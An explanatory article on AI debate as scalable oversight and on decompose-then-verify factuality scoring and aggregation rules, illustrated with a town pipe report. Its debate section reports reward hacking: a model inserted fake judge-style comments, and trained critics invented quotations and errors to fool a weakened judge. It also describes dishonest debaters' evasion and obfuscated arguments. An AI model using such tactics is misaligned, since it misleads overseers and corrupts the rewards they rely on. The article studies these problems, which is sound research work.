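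In the three successful pairs, judges approved incorrect answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This pattern is useful for training because approving a bad answer rewards the model for it, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward.

### What separated the successes from the failures

Every debater in the study was better at checking answers than at producing them, including the two whose judges gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues found two differences between those two pairs and the successful ones. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objection instead of just summarizing it. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking after a critic had spoken. The study can't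 show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairs and the two conditions always held or failed together.

In one programming problem, a critic helped by reducing the judgment of a whole program to a check of one small sum. The task was to build a tree, a branching diagram, with n points whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The answer's code rejected a request only if s was smaller than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples supplied with the problem, found no errors, and approved the code. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, found that the smallest possible sum was 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and rejected the code.

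In one failed case, the answer's code worked for every whole number except zero, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic correctly identified zero as the problem, although it misstated what the program would print. The judge had this decisive claim and could have checked it in one line. Instead, it wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which wasn't in the code, and approved the answer with 99% confidence. An official would make the same mistake by reading "The report ignores relining" and assuming the engineers must have considered it.

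The gains also shrink when the judge does better alone. When Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's instructions for the larger Qwen pair, the gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points because the judge did better without a critic. When they also replaced the judge with the larger model, the gain fell to 1.9 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Debate therefore helps most when the judge is clearly weaker than the critic but can still check what the critic points out.

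Long arguments were unnecessary in the successful pairs. Judges who saw only the answer and the critic's first statement reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time as judges who also read the rebuttals. With the Claude models, the short version cost about half as much per puzzle. The companion post *When does debate help a weak judge?* suggests a sequence of answer, critique and verdict for this kind of labeling, and recommends first testing on a small set of labeled cases whether the critic outperforms the judge.

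The judges in these pairs scored within three points of the critic. An overseer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict directly. A judge is valuable when the critic might mislead, but nobody had trained these critics to win.

People may make better use of a debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it did not improve when a single model argued for one statement. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. The human result is encouraging, but with only two options, 57.6% is still far from reliable.

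### What happens when debaters train to win

A critic trained for reward may learn to fool the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge supplies the reward. One model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned both to write mathematics solutions as Alice and to criticize them as Bob. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout training. It voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes favored Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure progress.

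Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy eventually fell. She learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's own, and by 30% of the way through training she did this in about 90% of solutions. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer, though the peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak, because without an answer key nobody knows when to stop training.

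Having the judge compare two solutions instead of assessing one did not help in this experiment, though having an opponent look for errors did. Comparison led to reward hacking even sooner than judging single solutions without a critic, because the judge chose partly on qualities other than correctness.

The benefit depended on a word limit for Bob's critiques. In early runs without one, his critiques grew long and he won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, Bob rarely conceded by the end of training, including when he was told to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and errors, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply partly made up for the weaker judge.

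Finding an error also did not always settle the verdict. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step. Once Bob had exposed such a step, the judge might still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer was right. The official faces the same difficulty if Bob shows that the report gives 31 bursts where the records show 30. The official can easily check that claim, but it has almost no bearing on whether the town should replace its pipes. The debaters therefore have to narrow the dispute to a claim that the judge can check and that settles the question.

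Models can also look for that claim without competing. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told two models with different answers to identify the crux of their disagreement, examine the evidence, and change their answers if persuaded. Weaker judges who read these exchanges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after standard debates. But the method assumes both models follow the instruction to seek the truth. It helps honest models explain themselves to an overseer, whereas the original debate proposal was meant to make honesty the winning strategy.

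### Disputes about wording

A claim short enough to check may be too short to have a clear meaning. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes tests of debate at OpenAI in 2019, in which people played both debaters and judges. Honest debaters defended the correct answer to a physics puzzle, and dishonest debaters defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In free-form debates, even careful judges who spent about an hour did not reach that accuracy. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject. Researchers are still studying such problems, for example in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

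Barnes and colleagues responded with stricter rules. Each debater broke an argument into a few short claims, the other objected to some of them, and the next round covered only one objection. A debater could concede a minor objection and carry on. These rules stopped debaters from changing the subject but made ambiguity a bigger problem, because a claim taken out of a longer argument loses the context that fixed its meaning.

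In one puzzle, an iceberg containing an air bubble floats in a tub. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's "displacement" increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does sink lower, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the tub overflow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch between these meanings depending on which half of the argument the opponent attacked.

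Alice could do this with the claim "Most of the pipes will fail within ten years, so the town must replace them." If "fail" means to leak at least once, the first half may be true, but a leak is no reason to replace a pipe. If it means to break beyond repair, the second half follows, but the first is probably false. A yes-or-no question doesn't remove the problem. "Should the town replace its pipes?" may have no better answer than "It depends which ones," and debaters assigned to yes and no could spend the whole debate arguing about what the question means.

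Barnes and colleagues respond with cross-examination. Bob questions a copy of Alice from earlier in the debate, before she knew which half of her argument he would attack. If the copy says that "fail" means to leak, Bob attacks the step from leaking to replacement. If different copies give different answers, he shows the official the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the official reads only the parts Bob quotes. The method seemed to help in practice, though the researchers thought a mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it. In their debates about technologies, Carro and colleagues used a simpler rule, requiring each debater to keep to one general position throughout.

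Unclear tasks can make judges and tests disagree even when nobody is trying to cheat. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges who read a debate approved 90% of the answers that failed the tests, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to flaws in the tasks and tests. One task was to produce a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. From January 1 to January 10 there are ten such dates, but code had to return nine to pass the test. Both debaters wrote code that returned ten, and the judge reasonably approved it even though it failed the test.

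The researchers found that 552 of the 1,140 tasks had instructions with more than one reasonable reading. Such instructions also let critics win easily, because a critic can truthfully predict that a reasonable answer will fail. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained learned a similar tactic on their own, complaining about ambiguities such as whether a problem was about real or complex numbers. Few instructions are as precise as a mathematics problem. An official's request for "advice on the pipes", for example, leaves critics far more to argue about.

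### Errors that neither side can locate

The halving method works only if Bob knows which half is wrong. Elizabeth Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem with a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes, playing both debaters, was sure that the distances were equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she also used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Under the rules at the time, the judge would have to accept an argument if nobody could point to a flaw in it.

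In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it. Suppose Alice argues for replacing the pipes by citing a 1,024-step simulation of how they will corrode, and one step is wrong. If Bob knows where the error is, he can lead the judge to it in ten rounds of halving. If he only knows that the conclusion is false and guesses each time, his chance of reaching the error is 1 in 1,024. The judge will almost always end up checking a correct step, and Alice will win.

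Writing out the whole argument for the judge would not solve this. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument short enough for an AI to follow can become impossibly long when every step has to be simple enough for a person. Debate avoids that length by exploring only one path through the argument, which is also why an error can stay hidden.

In *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim.

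In the corrosion example, Bob could give each step a probability of 1,023/1,024. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 1,024 steps are right would be about 37%, too low to support Alice's conclusion. To defend it, she has to show that Bob has misjudged a particular step. She can't do this if she doesn't know where the error is either, so hiding the error no longer helps her.

According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest opponent, provided that the arguments are stable. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims don't overturn its conclusion. This condition matters because errors too small for a judge to notice can together change the conclusion. If all 1,024 steps are correct, each of Bob's estimates is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point,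 but together they reduce the probability of an honest Alice's conclusion to 37%.

The guarantee therefore covers only some good arguments. Alice could defend replacing the pipes with an argument that holds even if several corrosion estimates are somewhat wrong, but not with one that needs every step to be exactly right. The errors in a real simulation are also unlikely to be independent, since many of its steps may rely on the same survey of the pipes.

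## How is a long answer split into claims, and what is lost?

Claim checking, which researchers call decompose-then-verify, covers the whole answer, whereas a debate leads the judge to one disputed claim. Because the verifier sees one claim at a time, it can miss anything that depends on how the claims fit together.

### Five steps on three sentences

Suppose the pipe report contains this passage:

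1. The town recorded 31 bursts last year, and 14 of them were on Mill Street.
2. They happened there because its pipes, which date from 1952, have corroded.
3. Without replacement, bursts could double within ten years, so the council should replace every pipe.

A model first splits each sentence into claims. The opening sentence yields two, "The town recorded 31 bursts last year" and "14 of them were on Mill Street." The causal sentence yields claims about the pipes' age and corrosion and, if the model keeps the word "because", the claim that corrosion caused the bursts. The last sentence yields a forecast and a recommendation.

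The verifier will see each claim without the others, so the model rewrites each one to make sense on its own. For example, the verifier can't check "14 of them were on Mill Street" without knowing what "them" means, so the model changes it to "Mill Street had 14 of the town's 31 water-pipe bursts in 2025."

The pipeline then drops whatever it can't check, including the recommendation, which is advice and not a statement of fact. The forecast is harder to classify because "could double" is compatible with almost any outcome. Some filters would drop it for that reason, but a careless rewrite might instead delete "could" and "without replacement", leaving a firm prediction that the report never made. Suppose the forecast survives intact.

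The last two steps are to search for evidence on each claim, here in the town's own records, and to return a verdict:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The town recorded 31 water-pipe bursts in 2025. | The repair log lists 31. | Supported |
| Mill Street had 14 of the town's 31 water-pipe bursts in 2025. | The repair log lists 14 there. | Supported |
| Mill Street's water pipes date from 1952. | The pipe register agrees. | Supported |
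| Mill Street's water pipes have corroded. | An inspection found corrosion. | Supported |
| Mill Street's water pipes burst in 2025 because they had corroded. | The repair log gives no causes. | Unsupported |
| Without replacement, the town's water-pipe bursts could double by 2036. | The records contain no forecast. | Unsupported |

The evidence supports four of the six claims. If the splitter had dropped the word "because" and the filter had removed the forecast, the evidence would have supported all four remaining claims, even though the report would be the same. The recommendation depends mostly on the two claims that would have disappeared.

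### How FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore differ

Current pipelines grew out of three earlier ones. For *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues had language models write short biographies and measured how much of each biography Wikipedia supported. They split sentences into smaller claims because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. In 2024, Wei, Yang and colleagues built SAFE, and Song, Kim and Iyyer built *VERISCORE*, both for a wider range of texts.

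| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Extracts every statement | Extracts every statement, with almost the same prompt | Extracts only events and states that evidence could confirm or refute |
| Rewrite | Leaves pronouns as they are | Replaces vague references in a separate step | Rewrites while splitting, using up to three sentences before and one after |
| Filter | None, though human annotators could mark claims irrelevant | Checks whether each claim is relevant | Ignores advice, opinion and fiction while splitting |
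| Evidence | Wikipedia passages | Google Search | Up to ten Google results for each claim |
| Verdict | A model answers "True" or "False" | A model rates each claim against the results | A model accepts a claim only if the results support every part of it |

FActScore's choices suit biographies. A claim such as "His notable film credits include The Game" is clear enough when everyone knows whose biography it comes from, but a report on pipes has no single subject. SAFE's extra steps address this, though Song and colleagues report that checking 100 claims took 35 minutes with GPT-4 and that the relevance check sometimes removed claims that a verifier could have checked.

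Song and colleagues asked three people to compare lists of claims from SAFE and VeriScore, and the three preferred VeriScore's list 93% of the time. The test favored VeriScore because the people were told to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce. Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

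VeriScore covers more of some kinds of text than others. It extracted about two checkable claims per sentence from biographies, fewer than one from ordinary chatbot conversations, and almost none from stories. An official who sees a high score for a report that is mostly advice should therefore ask how many claims the score covers.

People agree fairly easily on the verdicts. When Min and colleagues gave two annotators the same claims, the annotators agreed on 88–96% of them, depending on which system had written the biography. The automatic FActScore came within two percentage points of the human one for each of three systems, but this overstates how reliable automated verdicts are. One system needed a different verifier from the other two, and a score can be right even when verdicts are wrong, because mistaken approvals and mistaken rejections cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual claims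 better than a verifier based on the smaller LLaMA model, but its scores were less accurate for two of the three systems because most of its mistakes were approvals.

A claim can also be rejected without being false. When people checked 320 of VeriScore's claims against Google results, the results supported 55%, contradicted only 3% and left 42% unsettled. VeriScore labels both contradicted and unsettled claims "unsupported". In the pipe example, the label covers both a false number of bursts and a true cause that nobody wrote down.

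### Does the splitter change the score?

A score depends on how finely the answer is split, as well as on the answer itself. If a splitter added the claim "Mill Street has water pipes" to the table above, the evidence would support five claims out of seven instead of four out of six, and the score would rise from 67% to 71%. Real splitters also produce such claims. From a passage about a museum called Longwood House, SAFE extracted four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place."

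In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) changed only the method of splitting 6,000 biographies, which 12 models had written for the FActScore study, and the average FActScore changed. Depending on the method, the number of claims per biography that faithfully reflected the original sentences ranged from 20.0 to 42.3. The method that produced the most faithful claims gave lower FActScores than most of the others, so a developer who chose a splitter for its high scores could end up with one that produces fewer faithful claims.

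Some splitters also produced claims that the text never made. One grammar-based splitter turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil." Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, describes a more dangerous error, in which a splitter corrects a mistake as it rewrites. If a biography gives false information about an actor's birth and the splitter writes the correct date, the verifier will approve a claim the biography didn't contain.

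The differences are larger in longer answers. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues had the same small model split long answers from Microsoft's chatbot, using FActScore's instructions and then VeriScore's. FActScore's instructions produced about 73 claims per answer and VeriScore's produced 28. Neither set of claims helped much in judging whether a whole answer was factual. Balanced accuracy was 50.2% with FActScore's instructions and 52.2% with VeriScore's, compared with 50% for guessing. Separate small models split the answers and checked the claims, so stronger models might do better.

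In a more recent study, splitting caused much less trouble. In *VETSCORE* (2026), Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues checked AI-written answers to veterinary questions against the excerpts that the answers cited. Their splitter, Gemini 3 Flash, saw the preceding text as well as the segment it was splitting. They examined 120 segments, most of them about a sentence long, and found problems in 11. The splitter had slightly changed the meaning in five, left claims combined in three, left a reference unclear in two, and produced an uninformative claim in one. It had not invented or omitted anything.

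Kartáč and colleagues then corrected the 11 splits by hand and reran the rest of the pipeline. The scores of those segments changed by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average change over all 120 segments was 0.006.

Better models and more context probably explain part of the contrast with the earlier studies, but the studies also measured different things. Kartáč and colleagues counted departures from one way of splitting, whereas Wanner and colleagues compared several. One splitter can divide a biography into 20 claims and another can divide the same biography into 42 without either making a mistake. An official can therefore trust a good modern splitter to represent most sentences faithfully, but shouldn't compare a score of 0.9 from one pipeline with 0.8 from another.

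*MedScore* (2025) applied the same verification methods to claims that several splitters had extracted from medical answers, and found that changing the verification method also changed the scores greatly.

### Keeping the context with the claim

Causal sentences are hard to split. Song and colleagues give the example that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. If the splitter separates the victory from the reputation, a verifier could confirm both without learning whether one strengthened the other. If the splitter keeps the sentence whole, the verifier has to find evidence for the connection. Search results seldom state it, so VeriScore often marks such claims unsupported.

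Rules for tidying up splits can make the loss more likely. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) presents a program that checks whether each claim contains only one assertion. It flags any adverbial clause, which includes most clauses beginning with "because", "if" or "although", and tries to split the claim there. The pipe report's causal sentence would fail this check. The program also requires every name, date and number to be kept, since losing one can reverse a verdict, but losing "because" can reverse a verdict too.

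Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, keep the context by attaching it to the claim as separate labeled parts. Their system reduces a claim to a subject, a relation and an object, then adds qualifiers for details such as time, place, cause or sequence. The Mill Street claim could become:

- Base: Mill Street's pipes, burst, 14 times
- Time: 2025
- Cause: corrosion

The verifier reads all the parts together but can reject one and accept the rest. Here it could accept the number of bursts and the year but reject the cause. VeriScore would have to reject the whole claim, and if a splitter dropped the cause, the cause would not be checked at all.

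On 157 biographies that people had already checked, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the model that ran it. This is a modest improvement on VeriScore, whose scores differed by 8.7 to 9.0 points. Biographies also contain fewer arguments about causes than a report to a council would. On a harder set of answers covering subjects such as business and virology, TriQua kept the meaning of the original text slightly more often than VeriScore did.

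Splitting isn't always worthwhile. When Liu and colleagues gave models short claims with the relevant evidence, the models did best overall by judging each claim whole. The difference from TriQua was only 0.3 points on a 100-point accuracy measure with the largest model, but 4.1 with a smaller one. Checking the parts separately made the verdicts too strict, because one rejected part was enough to reject the whole claim.

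Magomere and colleagues instead have the splitter list the causal, temporal and other relations in a sentence before dividing it. Their splitter is given two sentences on either side, and TriQua's is given the preceding chunk of text. Both can preserve a "because" within a sentence, but neither is designed to connect a cost on the first page of the pipe report with a recommendation on the last.

### False stories made of true claims

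Even when every claim keeps its context, the order of the claims can mislead. Suppose the town raised the water pressure, pipes then burst on Mill Street, and engineers later found corrosion there. The report could read: "Engineers found corrosion in the pipes on Mill Street. The pipes burst. The town raised the water pressure." Each sentence is true, but the order suggests that corrosion caused the bursts and that the town raised the pressure in response. The council might replace pipes when it only needed to lower the pressure.

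*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test built from stories like this. The stories are based on 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini listed each summary's events in order, and a program shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new story one event at a time, with instructions to treat each event as happening after the ones before it.

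They made four false versions of every summary and measured the shuffling by the share of event pairs whose order was reversed. The easiest version to detect reversed 80–90% of pairs, and the hardest reversed 5–15%. The pipe story above reverses all three of its pairs. People examined a sample of 200 false stories and judged that at least 96% at each difficulty level had changed the meaning and at least 98% had kept the events themselves intact.

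Each evaluator saw the full source, such as the episode's transcript, and scored how well a story matched it. The measure was AUC, the probability that an evaluator scores a true story above a false one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 50%.

| Evaluator | What it judges | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | Separate claims | 50.5% |
| SummaC, better of two versions | Separate sentences | 55.9% |
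| AlignScore | Separate sentences | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Whole story | 58.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | Whole story | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | Whole story | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | Separate claims and the order of events | 65.3% |

The most informative comparison is between the rows that use GPT-4o mini. The model had some ability to detect false stories when it read them whole, but it did no better than chance with FActScore's procedure. The models tested all date from 2024 or 2025, so a stronger model might do much better on whole stories. It would improve much less with FActScore's procedure, because both versions of a story contain the same claims and the verifier never sees their order.

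Zheng and colleagues propose DoveScore as a remedy. It separates events from descriptions, such as "Octopuses have three hearts", which are true regardless of order. After checking each claim, it compares the order of the supported events in the source with their order in the story, and lowers the score if they differ. This restored what splitting had lost, but beat GPT-4o mini's reading of the whole story by only one point. On the most lightly shuffled stories, DoveScore reached 57.9%, slightly below the best whole-story reader. It also needs a source that contains the true sequence, and the town's records may not show whether the pressure rose before or after the pipes burst.

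### What else a list leaves out

Checking the order of events doesn't show what a report emphasizes. The pipe report could open with the 14 bursts on Mill Street and mention in an appendix that an inspection had found nine out of ten pipes sound. Another report could make the same claims but open with the inspection. FActScore gives every claim equal weight, so both reports would get the same score, although they would leave the council with opposite impressions.

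Omissions are harder to see because there is no claim to check. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England. It accurately includes that her father's annulment removed her from the line of succession and that her half-brother became king, but it omits how she became queen. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs can't account for missing information, whether the omission is accidental or deliberate. Kartáč and colleagues say the same of VetScore. SAFE and VeriScore partly compensate by giving higher scores to answers with enough supported claims, but the pipe report could easily reach the required number without mentioning relining.

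A verifier can also miss contradictions between sections. Suppose the pipe report bases its costs on 28 kilometers of pipe, from a 2015 register, and its timetable on 40 kilometers, from a 2025 survey. A verifier that checks each claim against a different document may approve both. FActScore assumes that its source doesn't contradict itself, which is reasonable for Wikipedia's biographies but not for decades of town records. Comparing every pair of the report's 40 claims would take 780 checks and still miss a contradiction that appears only when three claims are combined.

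The largest loss is the argument from the claims to the recommendation. VeriScore ignores advice, so changing only "The council should replace every pipe" to "The council should do nothing" would leave a report's score the same. FActScore would extract the recommendation, but would check whether a source supports it rather than whether it follows from the rest of the report. Min and colleagues say that FActScore isn't suitable for open-ended or debatable statements, or for writing that deceives by implication.

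The official could restore the argument by adding a claim such as "Given these costs and the condition of the pipes, replacing them is better than relining them." But that claim is about as hard to judge as the whole report, and so is a forecast of how long the pipes will last.

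## How do verdicts on claims become one score?

An aggregation rule is the formula that turns many verdicts into one score. Two reasonable rules can rank the same reports in opposite orders. Suppose the official has two reports on the pipes, and the verifier finds support for 9 of the 10 claims in Report A and 36 of the 45 in Report B.

### Precision, recall and length

Factual precision is S/T, where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total. Report A scores 0.90 and report B scores 0.80, although B contains four times as many supported claims. A report consisting of one true sentence would score 1.00, higher than both.

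SAFE and VeriScore offset this advantage of short answers by adding recall, which they define as min(1, S/K). K is the number of supported claims that an overseer expects from a full answer. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 9 of 10 | 36 of 45 |
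| Precision | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Recall, K = 20 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| F1@20 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

Report B now wins easily, but with K = 10, A would win by 0.90 to 0.89. Developers often set K to the median number of claims in answers from a group of models. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the question, so it can't be inferred from how many claims models usually make.

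*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of group alone can change F1@K by more than 0.1. The same biographies by Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.44 with K = 5 and 0.33 with K = 29. K was lowest when the group included several versions of a model that usually answered in a few words. The ranking of the six models compared on biographies stayed the same, but reports A and B show that a ranking can change when a short, precise answer competes with a long one.

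This kind of recall measures only quantity, so a report can still reach full recall without mentioning relining.

An answer with no claims needs a separate scoring rule because its S/T is 0/0. One model in the study by Amatya and colleagues often gave such answers to general instructions. Its average precision was 0.10 when the researchers scored those answers as zero and 0.78 when they excluded them.

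### When one false claim matters more than the rest

Suppose one of report B's nine false claims is that the town's water pipes have a pressure limit of 16 bar, when the true limit is 6. A council that relied on this claim could burst pipes all over town. The other eight errors are minor, such as the wrong year for a council meeting.

An overseer can allow for this by giving each claim a weight and dividing the weight of the supported claims by the total weight. The overseer can also score only the vital claims, or require all of them to be true. Each report in the table below makes four vital claims, including the pressure limit, and weighted precision gives each of these five times the weight of an ordinary claim. Report B has nine false claims in both columns.

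| Rule | Report A | Report B, limit right | Report B, limit wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1@20 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Weighted precision | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Precision on vital claims | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| All vital claims true | Yes | Yes | No |
| All claims true | No | No | No |

Precision and F1@20 are the same whether the error is dangerous or trivial. Weighted precision falls only slightly when the vital claim is wrong, because that claim is averaged with 41 ordinary ones. The strictest rule rejects all three reports, so it can't distinguish a dangerous report from one with a wrong date. Only the two rules that use only vital claims show a clear difference, and they require someone to know which claims are vital.

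In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label each claim in an answer as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, regardless of whether the claim was true. Their VITAL metrics include the share of vital claims that the evidence supports and a yes-or-no check for any unsupported vital claim. To detect omissions, GPT-4o also listed vital facts from source documents, and a second check tested whether the answer included them.

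To test these metrics, they had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then make two altered copies of each answer. One copy omitted the most important piece of information, and the other got it wrong. In one example, Geronimo became a leader of the Sioux instead of the Apache. These are the results for questions with a single answer:

| Measure | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
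| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital claims supported | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Answers missing a vital fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

FActScore fell by only six points when the answer was wrong and didn't fall at all when the answer was missing. The share of vital claims supported fell by 24 points. Checking for any unsupported vital claim caught about 90% of the wrong answers but also rejected 45% of the originals. Some of those originals probably contained real errors, since GPT-4o wrote them, but the test can't show how many were false alarms. GPT-4o also chose which fact to alter and which claims were vital, which makes the test easier than one based on people's priorities.

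The advantage nearly disappeared on open-ended questions, such as requests for a biography. When the key fact was wrong, the share of vital claims that were supported fell by seven points, while FActScore fell by five. Answers to these questions averaged about eleven vital claims, compared with four for single-answer questions, so one false claim lowered the share less. Wanner and colleagues add that it is often unclear which fact in a biography matters most, and a pipe report has the same problem.

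They also tried weights that decline steadily from the most important claim to the least, but these separated the altered answers from the originals less clearly than the yes-or-no checks did. Such weights also require every claim to be strictly more important than the next, which is seldom true. In their view, where the weights should come from remains an open question.

Jafari and colleagues apply weights to recall. They retrieve documents about the question, extract a list of facts, and have a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. They convert each rating to a number from 0 to 1 and add the two to get the fact's weight. Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts the answer covers divided by the total weight of all the facts on the list.

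Suppose the list for the pipe report has three facts. "Relining would cost half as much" gets 5 and 5, for a weight of 2; "The pipes date from the 1950s" gets 3 and 3, for a weight of 1; and "The town repairs bursts at night" gets 2 and 1, for a weight of 0.25. A report that omits only the relining fact has an ordinary recall of 2/3, or 0.67, but a weighted recall of 1.25/3.25, or 0.38.

The tested answers covered the few most important facts better than they covered the full list. But a fact gets onto the list only if the retrieved documents contain it, so relining would be missing if the search returned only the town's repair logs. *MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer the question and gives more weight to claims that more of them make. If none of those models mentions relining, it gets no weight.

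### When every claim has to be true

Requiring every claim to be true makes sense for a proof, where one false step can ruin the result, but it is very demanding for a long report. If a report makes fifty independent claims and each is 98% likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.98^50, or 36%. It would be 82% for ten claims and 2% for two hundred. To have a 90% chance that all fifty are true, each would have to be 99.8% likely to be true.

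The expected precision of these reports is 0.98 at every length, so a high score is weak evidence that a long report is free of errors. An official could reasonably accept each of the fifty claims and still be wrong to accept all of them together. Similarly, we can reasonably expect any given ticket in a fair 1,000-ticket lottery to lose, but we know that one will win.

The 36% figure assumes that the errors are independent. If all fifty claims rest on one survey with a 2% chance of being wrong, they are true or false together, and the probability that all are true is 98%. At the other extreme, if every report contained exactly one false claim, a different one each time, each claim would still be 98% likely to be true, but the probability that all are true would be zero.

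The rule is more practical when it applies only to vital claims. If four independent claims are each 98% likely to be true, all four will be true about 92% of the time. Rubric writers can similarly group a few criteria that must all be met.

### How the verifier's mistakes shift the score

The rules so far treat every verdict as correct, but verifiers sometimes reject true claims and accept false ones. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE rejected the claim that Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. His Wikipedia page supports the claim, but the short search excerpts that SAFE relied on did not mention it. In another case, repetitive excerpts led SAFE to conclude wrongly that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations.

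Suppose the verifier accepts a true claim with probability t and a false claim with probability f. If the true precision is θ, the measured precision will on average be

measured precision = tθ + f(1 − θ)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work through a case in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* where t is 0.9 and f is 0.3. A generator 40% of whose claims are true has a measured precision of 54%, and one with 90% true claims has 84%. The verifier's mistakes raise the weaker generator's score, lower the stronger one's, and shrink the gap between them from 50 points to 30. The two kinds of mistake cancel out only when 75% of the claims are true.

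Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

θ = (measured precision − f) / (t − f)

For the first generator, this gives (0.54 − 0.3)/0.6, or 0.40, the correct value. To estimate t and f, people have to check a sample of claims that the verifier has also judged. In one case with these error rates, Lee and colleagues calculate that getting a confidence interval narrower than ten points requires about 200 checked examples, even with unlimited automatic verdicts.

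The correction estimates how many claims are true without identifying which ones, so it is better for comparing generators over thousands of claims than for judging one report. Applied to report A's score of 0.90, it gives a true precision of 100%, but ten verdicts are far too few to establish that.

The correction also becomes unstable when t and f are close together. If they differ by only 0.1, it turns a two-point error in the measured precision into a twenty-point one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking this difference before trusting any corrected score.

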